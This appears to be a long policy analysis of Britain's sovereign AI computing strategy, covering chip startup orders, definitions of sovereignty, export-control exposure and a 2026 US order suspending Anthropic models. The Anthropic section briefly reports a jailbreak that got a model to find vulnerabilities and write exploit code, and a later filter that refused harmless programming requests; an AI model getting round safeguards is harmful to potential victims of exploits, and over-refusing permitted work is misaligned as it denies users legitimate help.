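There is little public evidence that any of the three designs works at scale. When the Fund invested in Fractile in November, one of its partners, Joséphine Kant, said the company's approach had "the potential to compete with the very best globally". In July, the Cabinet Office wrote with similar caution that chips like those of OLIX, then two years old, "could pave the way" for cheaper AI.

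Lumai may be the closest to a finished product. Its chief executive, Xianxin Guo, said the government had selected Lumai's Iris servers, so it has a complete machine to offer. The Hardware Plan claimed in June that Lumai's method "is delivering" better performance and energy efficiency than conventional chips, but gave no measurements. None of the three companies seems to have published independent tests of the hardware the state is buying.

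The timetable leaves limited room for mistakes. A factory usually takes several months to make the first chips from a finished design, and engineers then need more time to test them. A serious fault can mean changing the design and having the chips made again. A company might still be ready for early 2028 if it has to do this once in 2027, but probably not if it has to do it twice.

Late or faulty chips need not stop the supercomputer from opening, because its core will use established hardware. DSIT has asked organisations that want to host the machine how they would install and test the new equipment and deal with technical problems. Late or faulty chips would still leave users with less computing power than the government planned. The £146.8 million is about two-thirds of what Isambard-AI cost, so it could have bought a substantial number of ordinary GPUs.

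### The state as investor and customer

The government became a shareholder in two of the three companies shortly before it announced the orders. At the end of July, the Sovereign AI Fund joined a funding round of at least 100 million for OLIX. On 11 November, the Fund and the British Business Bank joined a round of more than £500 million for Fractile. Ministers announced Fractile's contract 25 days later.

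The overlap between the state's investments and its purchases was deliberate. The Hardware Plan says the Fund will work with ARIA's testing lab to find technologies for public computers, including the AIRR. As an investor, the state can see a company's finances and technical plans in more detail than most customers can, which should help it avoid ordering from a company that is about to fail. Its shares also give taxpayers part of the gain if a public order helps the company succeed.

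That part is probably very small. The government has not disclosed the size of either stake, but Fractile's latest round valued it at more than £5 billion. If the Fund had spent £50 million on Fractile, a tenth of its budget, it would own about 1 per cent of the company. If the state's order then added £200 million to Fractile's value, the Fund would gain £2 million. A third of the AMC is worth about £49 million, so the state will have to get most of its return from the hardware.

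The conflict of interest is more political than financial. Ministers have publicly praised Fractile and OLIX, put public money into them and promised to put their chips in the national supercomputer. If one of them delivered a chip that narrowly missed its target, officials would be under pressure to accept it, because rejecting it would lower the company's value and embarrass the ministers who chose the company. The same pressure could affect who wins the £250 million.

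Lumai's contract is some evidence that the government did not simply order from companies it owned shares in. A losing company would still struggle to find out whether it lost on merit. The government could address much of this by publishing the benchmark and the test results, and by having people with no role in the investments decide on acceptance. It does not appear to have explained how it keeps acceptance decisions separate from its investments.

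### Does the money have to go to British firms?

In June, Raconteur objected that nothing reserved the £150 million for British chip firms. The UK government had summarised the money as a commitment to buy from "innovative startups and British firms", and The Next Web's *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* made the stronger claim of "guaranteed demand" for them.

Raconteur's reading of the rules was right, but British companies won every contract in the first round. It isn't clear how many foreign companies competed, if any. American startups such as Etched and d-Matrix also design inference chips, so the product description did not rule them out.

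Ministers may have had a legal reason for not promising the money to British firms. Procurement law generally requires equal treatment for suppliers from countries, including the United States, whose trade agreements with Britain cover public contracts. An openly British-only competition could have led to a legal challenge unless the government relied on an exemption, such as the one for national security.

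Raconteur's objection still applies to the larger purchase, worth £250 million. The government did not suggest in June that British firms would have an advantage in it. By 2028, established companies may sell better inference chips than they do now, which would make it harder for the government to justify buying a British product that costs more or does less. A British company that wins a contract may still have its chips made abroad, as most chip designers do.

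### Testing in Bristol, Durham and elsewhere

A startup needs evidence that its hardware works before it can win a large order. It can get some at the Scaling Inference Lab, which the company CommonAI runs for ARIA. The lab aims to compare the performance of each complete system it builds with that of products already on the market, according to ARIA's *Scaling Inference Lab*.

Testing a chip by itself can be misleading. Suppose a system spends 60 per cent of its time on calculations and 40 per cent moving data between chips. A new chip that calculates twice as fast would reduce the total time by only 30 per cent. A networking company such as Oriole, in turn, can't show what its product is worth without another company's processors.

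Suraj Bramhavar, who directs the programme at ARIA, is also testing his theory that costs will fall faster if engineers combine low-power chips with new networks and software, using open interfaces so that parts from different companies work together. Most of the industry instead tries to raise performance by integrating its own components more tightly. If he is right, the open approach would help small British firms, which can rarely supply a whole system. Nvidia's success with tightly integrated systems is evidence against his theory.

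The Cabinet Office said in December that the lab was already running real workloads on British hardware, but it didn't name the companies. On 8 December, ministers raised their contribution from £20 million to £25 million. This is in addition to £50 million from ARIA (EconoTimes, *Britain Says AI Hardware Support Topped £300 Million Since June*, 2026), so the total is about £75 million.

Ministers also announced £9.8 million for the AIRR Foundry, a specialist supercomputer at Durham University. British companies will be able to install their hardware there and show it running real AI work to potential customers and investors. The Foundry's purpose overlaps with the lab's, but it seems to emphasise demonstration over measurement. Durham already runs COSMA, a national supercomputer for cosmology, so it has staff who know how to run a large research machine. The Foundry costs about 1 per cent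 as much as the planned AIRR supercomputer, which makes it a relatively cheap place to find out whether a product works.

### Selling through the government's cloud contracts

The National Cloud Infrastructure Programme could eventually be worth more to chip companies than the AMC. The Hardware Plan describes it as "multi-billion pound", so even at £2 billion, a 10 per cent share for new hardware would be £200 million. The Plan presents it as the place where British companies can deploy at scale after they have proved themselves on research computers.

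It will also be harder to sell into. Researchers on the AIRR may put up with an unfamiliar chip if it is fast, but a department that runs benefits or tax systems mainly wants them to keep working. A startup would presumably have to persuade a cloud company to install its chips, and that company would have to be confident of getting replacements and software updates for years. The Plan does not explain how the programme will get cloud companies to take that risk.

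### Sovereign AI's procurement scheme

The state also buys from AI startups through Sovereign AI's R&D Procurement Scheme, which pays a company to develop and test a product for a particular public sector problem. The scheme focuses on products at the demonstrator stage, according to HTN's *First procurement competitions launch for £100m sovereign AI scheme*. Sovereign AI's staff assess bids with technical experts and the departments that have the problems.

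In September, Sovereign AI's *Procurement* page put the budget at up to £100 million. It has since risen to up to £180 million. The first four competitions were for NHS productivity, defence, the safe use of AI agents and more efficient computing. BIST and the Scaling Inference Lab lead the computing competition, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. A chip company too young for the AMC could enter that competition.

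Companies keep the intellectual property they develop under the scheme, and Sovereign AI encourages them to sell the results elsewhere. This makes the contracts more attractive to startups, whose investors would not want the state to own the main product. But the state may later have to pay for technology whose development it funded, unless the contracts give it a licence.

Doubleword and Arondite won the first contracts on 2 December, according to *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (Wraight, 2026). Doubleword, which had received free time on Isambard-AI in April, will get £2 million over 18 months and will give government departments access to open-weight AI models (which anyone can download and run) on British computers. The project is called His Majesty's Token Service, and Doubleword will test it first on the AIRR.

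Doubleword aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. It had already tripled the efficiency of inference on Isambard-AI in 2026 through better software alone. That cuts the computing needed for each answer by two-thirds, so the target looks achievable unless the improvement applied only to certain kinds of work. Departments will also use the service to compare open models with closed ones hosted abroad on cost, speed, energy use and performance in real government tasks.

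Doubleword's work could make it harder for the chip companies to compete. If software lets an existing GPU do three times as much, a new chip that was three times better than the GPU loses its advantage. Fractile, OLIX and Lumai will have to beat GPUs running the best software available in 2028, and the state is paying to improve that software too.

Arondite, a defence company founded by a former army officer and an engineer, will work for the Ministry of Defence. The Royal Navy and 16 Air Assault Brigade already use its Cobalt software, and the contract will add a way to replace one AI model with another without rebuilding the systems around it. Wraight gives the value of Doubleword's contract but not Arondite's. Doubleword's contract uses about 1 per cent of the £180 million budget, so most of the money probably remains for later rounds. The next round was due to open on 7 December.

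## What does the government mean by sovereignty?

The Starmer government mostly used "sovereignty" to mean leverage, with other countries needing British technology enough that they would hesitate to cut Britain off from theirs. The government did not mean that Britain should make everything itself. But ministers also used the word to mean having computers located in Britain, successful British companies, or control over who gets access, and a country can have any one of these without the others.

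### What ministers said

In his 2025 Action Plan, Clifford used "sovereign compute" to mean computing that the public sector owns or allocates. He distinguished it from private data centres in Britain and from computing abroad that Britain could use by agreement with its allies. Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, later complained that the Action Plan never defined the term. Her complaint is a little unfair, because Clifford's description works well enough for a public supercomputer. But his description doesn't cover who makes the chips or who could stop their supply.

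The Compute Roadmap of July 2025 had broader aims. The government's Hardware Plan summarises them as increasing public AI computing, greatly expanding private data centres in Britain, and turning the resulting demand into sales for British technology firms. Only the public computers fit Clifford's definition. Private investors had confirmed £28 billion for the data centres by June 2026.

Narayan gave the fullest official definition in a Commons debate on 10 March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He said sovereignty is a state's ability to have "strategic leverage" over a technology, so that it can keep getting the inputs it needs and protect its wider economic and security aims. He described three steps towards it. A country first needs enough chips to do anything with AI, and then several suppliers so that it can bargain with them. Finally, it should build its own technology in the areas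 that matter most.

Onwurah asked Narayan whether a large language model was one of those parts, and whether it had to be British. He thought such models were "pretty important" but said there was no binary answer. Less than two weeks later, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a written answer, *Government Departments*, that no single definition was internationally agreed and that officials were still working through the issues. Onwurah wrote to him for more detail. Narayan (2026) replied in a letter dated 15 April. Its section headed "Defining sovereignty and Government position" lists programmes but contains no definition.

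Kendall defined AI sovereignty a fortnight later, in a speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. For Britain, she said, it means reducing over-dependence and increasing resilience in key national priorities (Kendall, 2026, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*). She wanted Britain to become an "indispensable partner" to other countries by backing its own AI companies and working with other middle-sized powers.

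She used much the same language in June in her foreword to the Hardware Plan, writing that Britain would seek "strength, resilience, and strategic leverage" in the areas that mattered most rather than try to replicate every part of the global supply chain. At London Tech Week, according to Hazell, Narayan argued that sovereignty meant having enough leverage for the country to make its own choices. Sovereign AI describes sovereignty in more commercial terms, as the Fund finding fields where Britain can lead and helping companies in those fields win globally.

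All these statements reject self-sufficiency, but they set different goals. A British chip company could become very successful by selling all its chips to American data centres. That would meet the Fund's definition but not Kendall's, because Britain would be as dependent on imported chips as before.

Ministers were also reluctant to say which technologies they meant. Starmer refused to publish a list because it would reveal the country's weaknesses to hostile states, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). Onwurah's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee rejected this argument in July in *Science diplomacy* (2026). The MPs argued that Russia and China probably know Britain's weaknesses already, while British companies don't know what the government wants them to build. They suggested that ministers could share anything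 really sensitive in confidence with Parliament's intelligence committee.

The MPs' argument is stronger, because the government had already publicly named chip companies, priority fields and a budget, so a list of priorities would have revealed little more. Kendall came close to providing such a list the day after the report, when she told the committee that she would like sovereign capability in frontier models, chips and compute, as Onwurah recounted in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026).

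Frontier models were a notable addition. When an MP asked in February about the merits of a state-backed frontier laboratory, Narayan had said the aim was to get access to the world's best models while safeguarding national interests. At the July hearing, Kendall's most senior official mentioned £60 million for two groups of universities to develop British models, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). That money is useful for research but far too little to build a rival to the leading American models.

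### Four meanings

Researchers also use the word in more than one way. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that "sovereign" can mean that a capability is located in a country, or that a domestic organisation also owns it. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, separate three levels: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. For example, a data centre in Britain can belong to an American company or, even if British-owned, use American chips.

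Ownership and location still don't settle who can turn a machine off. The University of Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) argues that what matters strategically is where control lies, rather than where the technology comes from. Ministers' idea of leverage is different again, because it concerns what Britain could do to others. That gives four meanings to test:

- Location: the machines are in Britain.
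- Ownership: the British state or a British organisation owns them.
- Control: Britain decides who uses them, and nobody abroad can shut them down or stop them being maintained.
- Leverage: other countries need something from Britain and could not easily replace it.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, explains that a state has authority over what happens on its territory but can also claim authority over its own companies abroad. An American company that runs a data centre in Britain therefore has to obey British law and may also have to obey an American order about the same servers.

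### Who supplies the public machines?

The table applies these distinctions to the two AIRR machines now listed for users and to the £750 million supercomputer due in full by 2030.

| | Isambard-AI | Zenith | Planned AIRR supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Bristol | Cambridge | Not announced |
| Owner | Probably the University of Bristol, with state funding | Probably the University of Cambridge, with state funding | Not announced |
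| Operator | University of Bristol | University of Cambridge | Not announced, but DSIT wanted a British organisation |
| System builder | Hewlett Packard Enterprise (US) | Dell (US), with AMD | Not announced |
| Chip designer | Nvidia (US), partly using designs from Arm (UK) | AMD (US) | Established suppliers for the core; Fractile, OLIX and Lumai (UK) for some inference hardware |
| Chip manufacturer | TSMC (Taiwan) | TSMC (Taiwan) | Not announced, but probably TSMC for the core |
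| Foreign law that could interrupt supply or support | US and Taiwanese export controls | US and Taiwanese export controls | US export controls, and those of any country where the chips are made |

The strategy achieves sovereignty in the sense of keeping the computers in Britain. Isambard-AI and Zenith are in England, and DSIT invited only British organisations to host the next machine. British courts have authority over all of them, and no foreign government could seize them without military force. But this is also the easiest kind of sovereignty to achieve. Nebius, which is based in Amsterdam, will meet the same standard by installing Nvidia hardware in Britain.

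The public machines also do well on ownership. Universities are independent charities, so the machines are not state-owned, but public bodies paid for them and decide who gets time on them, which meets Clifford's definition. Isambard-AI comes close to meeting the strict definition used by the law firm Pinsent Masons, which requires the infrastructure, its operator and its governance to be in a single jurisdiction. Neither definition covers where the chips came from.

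Outside the AIRR, the government does not aim for British ownership. The Hardware Plan aims to anchor more chip work in the country "from both UK and internationally headquartered firms". It counts the large UK semiconductor factories run by Seagate and Vishay, both foreign multinationals, among Britain's strengths. The Plan recognises that some defence uses need much stricter national control, but it does not extend that standard to public computing in general.

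### What could a foreign government stop?

Control is harder to judge, because a machine depends on more than its owner to keep running. University staff at Bristol and Cambridge decide who can log in, under rules set by British officials. An American order could close a British startup's account with an American cloud company, but it could not remove the startup from Isambard-AI in the same way. Nvidia presumably cannot switch the machine off remotely either.

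New chips, spare parts and software updates are more vulnerable. American export controls apply to goods that leave the United States, but the foreign direct product rule extends them to some goods made elsewhere with American technology, software or equipment. Factories that make advanced chips rely on American equipment, so the United States can claim authority over a chip that a Taiwanese company makes and sends straight to Britain.

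Onwurah raised this rule in the March debate, along with the entity list, a register of organisations that companies need an American licence to supply. The US government seems unlikely to add the University of Bristol to that list, but if it did, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia might need permission to send the university a replacement part or a software update, and neither Parliament nor a British court could overrule the decision.

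An installed machine could keep running for some time without replacement chips. If 5 per cent of Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips failed each year and the university could not replace them, about 4,670 would still work after three years. Missing security updates might cause trouble sooner, and the machine would fall further behind newer ones, but its users would have time to adjust. The planned supercomputer is more vulnerable for now because most of its hardware has yet to arrive.

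British chip designs reduce this risk less than they seem to. A British designer will probably use American software to lay out a chip and an overseas factory to make it. The Hardware Plan promises small firms better access to design software and to foreign factories, because the most advanced manufacturing is concentrated in a few places. If those factories use American equipment, the United States could extend its controls to the British chips too. Ordering from Fractile or OLIX gives the state another supplier, but American law could still apply to its chips.

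Buying from several companies has the same limitation. The AIRR has used chips from Nvidia, Intel and AMD, so it does well on the second of Narayan's steps. If Nvidia raised its prices, the government could threaten to buy from AMD. That threat would not help against an American export ban, which would cover both companies, or a blockade of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its advanced chips.

The strategy achieves partial control over public supercomputers. Britain decides who uses them but needs foreign permission to repair, expand and eventually replace them.

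Britain has much less control over private computing. The country hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Foreign cloud companies own most of the rest of the capacity in Britain and operate it through a "control plane", the software that starts servers and checks who may use them. If a company or its government withdrew access to that software, British customers could lose the use of servers located in Britain.

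The difference matters for the AIRR's planned cloud credits because most of the providers are likely to be American, as informationmatters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3* points out. The newsletter rightly calls the arrangement "aggregation and access, not control", although using several providers would still help if only one failed. A startup that moved from Isambard-AI to these credits might get computing sooner, but a foreign government could interrupt it more easily.

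The US CLOUD Act adds a different risk by allowing American authorities to demand data that an American company controls, even if the data is stored in Britain. The Act matters little for a startup on Isambard-AI, where a British university holds the files, but much more for one that uses an American cloud. In his April letter, Narayan replied that the government had assessed the Act before approving certain transfers of personal data to the United States, and that British organisations must keep such data protected. His reply is reasonable on privacy but doesn't address export controls or a sudden loss of service.

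American suppliers have tried to reassure foreign governments. Emily Darlington, a Labour member of Onwurah's committee, told PoliticsHome that companies such as Amazon Web Services and Palantir had repeatedly described themselves as separate from the American government. She thought it was "not clear" that they could resist an order from that government. Many American suppliers now sell "sovereign" services, with local data storage or locally run models. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* found that the products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI can increase a country's control over its computing and data, but often change the form of its dependence on the supplier rather than ending it.

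An opposition MP said in the March debate that Kendall had been asked how far public services relied on American clouds and had replied that the government did not measure it. Narayan's April letter mentions a new team to collect that information. Under Kendall's definition of sovereignty, ministers need these figures to show that they have reduced an over-dependence.

### How much leverage does Britain have?

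The chip designer Arm is probably Britain's best claim to leverage. Nearly everyone with an internet connection uses a device that contains Arm's technology, according to the UK government. Every chip in Isambard-AI also contains it. Replacing Arm's designs across the industry would take years. Because Arm is based in Cambridge, British export controls apply to it. In 2022 Arm reportedly decided not to offer its most powerful designs to the Chinese company Alibaba, because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse export licences.

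That example shows that British law can affect a foreign buyer when Britain and the United States agree. Using Arm against the United States would be different, because the Japanese group SoftBank owns most of the company, its shares trade in New York, and many of its largest customers are American. A British threat to withhold Arm's designs would damage one of the country's most valuable companies and might lead it to leave Britain.

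The Netherlands and Taiwan are the usual models of countries that are indispensable to a supply chain. Julia Lopez, the Conservative technology spokesperson, cited both in the March debate when she asked how Britain could become indispensable too. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which puts the Netherlands in about as strong a position as a country of its size could hope for. This gave the Dutch government a say in negotiations over ASML's sales to China, but it did not have a free choice, and it restricted those sales after years of American pressure.

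The new chip companies are much further from that position. Fractile, OLIX and Lumai have not yet delivered the hardware the state ordered. In her April speech, Kendall said 5 per cent of a trillion-dollar AI chip market would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue. That would be an enormous economic success, but it might provide little leverage, which depends on how hard a product is to replace. A customer who could replace a British inference chip with an American one in a few months would have little reason to fear losing it.

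Britain's AI Security Institute may be a better short-term asset. Kendall pointed out that the institute had tested Anthropic's claims about the hacking ability of its Mythos model, and that many countries wanted to work with it. Its expertise gives American companies and foreign governments a reason to keep talking to Britain. Britain gains influence from this but can't use it as a threat, because a developer could release a model without the institute's help.

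The strategy has achieved least so far on leverage, the meaning of sovereignty that ministers preferred. Leverage is an aim for the 2030s, and Arm and the institute are a modest start.

### Partnership, and what it leaves exposed

The government replies that it chose to rely on foreign suppliers. Kendall said in April that Britain would keep using the best technology and welcoming foreign investment because public services and the economy needed both. The Hardware Plan also commits the government to working with established global suppliers while backing British ones. Oliver Ilott, a senior DSIT official, went further at a London Tech Week panel that Hazell attended, saying he wanted Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy overseas models.

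There is a good case for this approach. Brookings (2026) argues that no country can separate itself entirely from the research, supply chains and data behind AI, so governments should manage their dependence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says a country that trails the leaders in AI may gain more from adopting the technology quickly than from pursuing sovereignty. If Britain had refused American chips, it would not have Isambard-AI, and the startups that have used it would have had to wait for hardware still in development.

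Critics reply that leverage Britain has not yet built can't protect anyone. In June 2026, an American export order cut British users off from Anthropic's newest models, even though Britain has Arm, the AI Security Institute and a close alliance with the United States. Onwurah called this proof of a "kill switch". Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports her warning that leverage "may not be sufficient" and that the government needed a realistic plan for its own capabilities in critical areas.

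The order shows that Britain's existing strengths did not earn it an automatic exemption. Because it applied to foreigners in general, it does not show how Washington would behave in a dispute with Britain alone. The first British chips for the AIRR are due in early 2028. Even if they work perfectly, other countries will need time to become dependent on them, and until then the protection Britain gets from partnership will depend on its partners' willingness to provide it.

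Some of the critics would accept foreign technology if Britain had a computing reserve of its own. The Oxford researchers recommend sovereign control over the computing needed for critical national functions, and developing advanced models jointly with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) similarly proposes having enough computing in Britain to run the AI that critical services depend on, with any surplus going to startups, universities and projects shared with other middle powers.

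That target is more modest than matching the United States and easier to check than leverage. It also suits the planned supercomputer's emphasis on inference. But the AIRR is a research service, and a hospital or power company would need guaranteed round-the-clock capacity and models it was allowed to keep using. Officials can pause some AIRR projects, which would help in an emergency, but they do not appear to have published an estimate of how much computing the country's critical services would need.

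## Why should the state pay, and what do critics say?

The government gives four reasons for spending public money on AI computing. It says that startups can't get enough computing power, good companies will leave Britain if they aren't supported, dependence on foreign technology is a security risk, and AI chips could become a large British industry.

### Does a lack of computing hold startups back?

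The UK government described poor access to computing as "a serious bottleneck" for AI developers when it launched the Hardware Plan. DSIT (2025) had argued a year earlier, in an evidence annex to the Compute Roadmap, that high prices keep researchers and small firms out of AI, and that the market supplies too little computing because computing is a public good. It put the price of one Nvidia H100 GPU at up to £36,000.

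Computing is not a public good in the economist's sense. People can use a public good, such as street lighting, without paying and without leaving less for others. The owner of a GPU can easily shut out people who don't pay, and when one startup uses an hour of GPU time, another can't use that hour. A high price is also not a market failure in itself.

DSIT could have made the better argument that some good projects go unfunded because research often benefits people who did not pay for it, and because investors find it hard to judge a model before it has been trained. Both are reasonable grounds for a subsidy, but they apply as much to salaries and laboratory equipment as to compute, and a cash grant would let the startup decide what it lacked most.

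DSIT's most concrete example of harm comes from RETFound, a model that detects disease from eye scans. Researchers at Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London trained it on 1.6 million images. They had only 8 to 16 GPUs for a month, so they shrank each image from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 128 by 128, discarding about 98 per cent of the pixels. Sixteen GPUs for a month is less than 12,000 GPU hours, which a startup in the same position could now get from a single Rapid Access award. The example is therefore a good argument for small awards, but it provides little evidence for or against awards of a million hours.

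The official evaluations are favourable but mostly concern universities, the heaviest users of the AIRR. Salmon reports that the vast majority of users surveyed thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access. A companion study of Britain's AI computing investments gave a central estimate of £6 in return for every £1 of public money. Any such estimate depends on what users would have done without the public investment. If a startup would have rented the same chips anyway, the free hours saved it money, but its product shouldn't be counted as a result of the public spending.

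British AI companies as a group are not short of money. Investors put a record £2.9 billion into them in 2024, according to RSM UK's *Spotlight on*. All the computing time that applicants to the Sovereign AI Fund requested would cost about £280 million at commercial prices, roughly a tenth of that investment.

A few large deals probably took much of the money, though. Britain had over 5,800 AI companies that year, so the average was about £500,000 each. Even a company that received the average and spent it all on compute could buy only 119,000 GPU hours. The compute bottleneck is therefore believable for startups that need a big training run before they have anything to show investors. Nobody seems to have counted these startups.

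The government could find out how much free computing helps startups. UKRI settles some of its awards partly by lottery, so officials could compare firms that won the draw with similar firms that lost it, and see which raised more money or released a product. The same comparison would not work for the Sovereign AI Fund, because it picks companies on merit and they ought to do better than the rejected ones even if the computing makes no difference.

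### Does support keep companies in Britain?

In her foreword to the Hardware Plan, Kendall complained that British breakthroughs are too often "commercialised elsewhere" (UK government). DeepMind, Arm and Graphcore show why that happens, and only one of them was short of computing power.

DeepMind is the best example for the government's argument. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million, and DeepMind's founders have said that Google's computing power was part of the appeal. But DeepMind later needed far more than a startup programme could provide. It lost £477 million in 2019 alone, nearly as much as the Sovereign AI Fund's whole budget. Free time on a supercomputer might have delayed the sale by a year or two.

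Arm had no such problem. It was a profitable public company when SoftBank bought it for about £24 billion in 2016. It later chose to list its shares in New York, where technology companies expect to find more investors and higher prices. Publicly funded computing would not have affected the sale or the listing. The government got more from bargaining over the takeover, when SoftBank made binding promises to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and double its British workforce within five years.

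Graphcore, a Bristol company that designed AI chips, is the most useful comparison for Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. It raised about $700 million and reached a valuation of $2.8 billion in 2020, but customers largely stayed with Nvidia. In 2022 it lost about $205 million on revenue of $2.7 million. In 2023 it asked ministers to reserve part of the new supercomputing budget for British chips, but they bought from Nvidia and Intel. SoftBank acquired Graphcore in 2024, reportedly for less than investors had put in.

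An advance market commitment might have helped Graphcore. An order of £49 million, an equal share of the December contracts, would have been worth more than 20 times its annual revenue, and other buyers would have seen its chips at work in a national machine. But the order would have covered only about four months of Graphcore's losses at the 2022 rate. If the company's main difficulty was that programmers preferred Nvidia's software, a government order would only have postponed the problem.

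The MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee offered a different diagnosis in July. According to Computer Weekly, they blamed the loss of British technology on a lack of specialist funds, too few investors able to lead large funding rounds, and a small home market, but did not list computing as a cause. On this view, the British Business Bank's £150 million for hardware companies addresses the problem better than free GPU hours do, although one fund can't do much about the size of the market.

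Ministers can fairly reply that they offer computing alongside investment, visas and government contracts, and that founders weigh the whole package. That package may well influence where a young company hires its first 20 researchers, but it is much less likely to affect a sale ten years later, long after the company has used its computing hours.

### The Anthropic shutdown of June 2026

Ministers also argue that a country can lose foreign AI without warning. Four days after Starmer's speech, Britain did.

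On 9 June, the American company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence.

At 5.21 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using its Fable and Mythos models. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would disable both models for every customer, Americans included, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the same events and named the Commerce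 Department as the source of the order. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

The US government acted because of a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

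Starmer's office lobbied for a British exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cited a source who told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of this. It also reported that the Americans had wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether while officials assessed them, and had not set out to target Britain or Europe. Narayan called the restrictions evidence that Britain needed more sovereign AI capability.

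Access came back in stages. On 26 June, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. The group comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). British users had had Fable 5 for three days before losing it for about 19 days. Foreign organisations in the Mythos programme may have waited longer, because Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still discussing wider access with the US government.

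Fable 5 came back with a new filter that Anthropic had trained. The filter blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also refused harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The settlement also came with conditions, which Sobhan (2026) describes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. In a letter, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, listed Anthropic's commitments, which included reporting malicious activity to the US government. He reserved the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request. British access to the best American models thus came to depend partly on understandings between American companies and their government, to which Britain was not a party.

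The immediate damage was probably small, because few firms can have built a product around a model in three days and Opus 4.8 was still available. The precedent is more serious. Washington did almost exactly what the Bennett School had warned of eight months earlier, in October 2025, when it said the US could cut off AI models by executive action and leave the affected governments with no recourse.

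The New Statesman (2026) compared Britain's reliance on American AI with Trident, its nuclear missile system, which also depends on American technical support. The reliance on AI looks worse, because AI models have no equivalent of the long-standing agreement between the two governments that covers Trident. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* mentioned talk of a "trusted partner" scheme, but Washington had not committed to it.

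### What would British computers have changed?

More chips in Bristol would not have kept Fable 5 running. Because the order applied to people rather than places, Britons would have lost access even if Anthropic had been running the model on Isambard-AI. Anthropic also does not share the model's files, so nobody else could have run a copy.

A public supercomputer could have run a substitute. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, releases its Kimi models for others to download. A British security team running a copy on Isambard-AI could have kept working, and no American official could have withdrawn the model. Some government departments would have refused to use a Chinese model, which is an argument for having a British or European one ready.

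Capacity would soon have run out. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, so one copy might need 16 of Isambard-AI's chips. The whole machine could hold about 340 copies, but all other work on it would have to stop. If each copy served 100 people at a time, 34,000 people could use the model at once. That might be enough for the country's cyber defenders, but it is far too few for its businesses.

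Isambard-AI's chips are also American, but they would keep working for years after an export ban, whereas Anthropic turned off its models in an evening.

Security is therefore a good reason to keep a stock of installed chips, with tested models ready to run on them and an agreed list of who would get access in an emergency. His Majesty's Token Service, the Doubleword project to run open models for government departments, comes closer to this than most of the June package. Free training time for a startup that designs microbes may be worthwhile, but it would not have helped anyone who lost access on 12 June.

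### The $50 billion claim

The UK government bases its industrial argument on the world market for AI chips, which it expects to reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s. It says that 5 per cent of that market would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue and tens of thousands of well-paid jobs.

The multiplication is right, and the market forecast is at least plausible. The Hardware Plan uses a slightly different but compatible figure of over $1 trillion by 2030 for all semiconductors. If AI chips made up half of that total in 2030 and kept growing at 30 per cent a year, the recent rate given in the Plan, they alone would pass $1 trillion in less than three years.

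The 5 per cent is an assumption. Ministers say "if Britain could secure" it and don't explain why they chose that number over 1 or 10 per cent. A study that DSIT commissioned and published on the same day makes it look very ambitious. The whole British semiconductor sector, which makes more than AI chips, had revenue of £10.6 billion in 2024/25. The study forecast about £14 billion in 2030, or £17 billion if growth was high. At the exchange rate in the government's press release, $50 billion is about £36 billion, more than double the high forecast. The dates differ by a few years, but the sector would still have to grow much faster than forecast.

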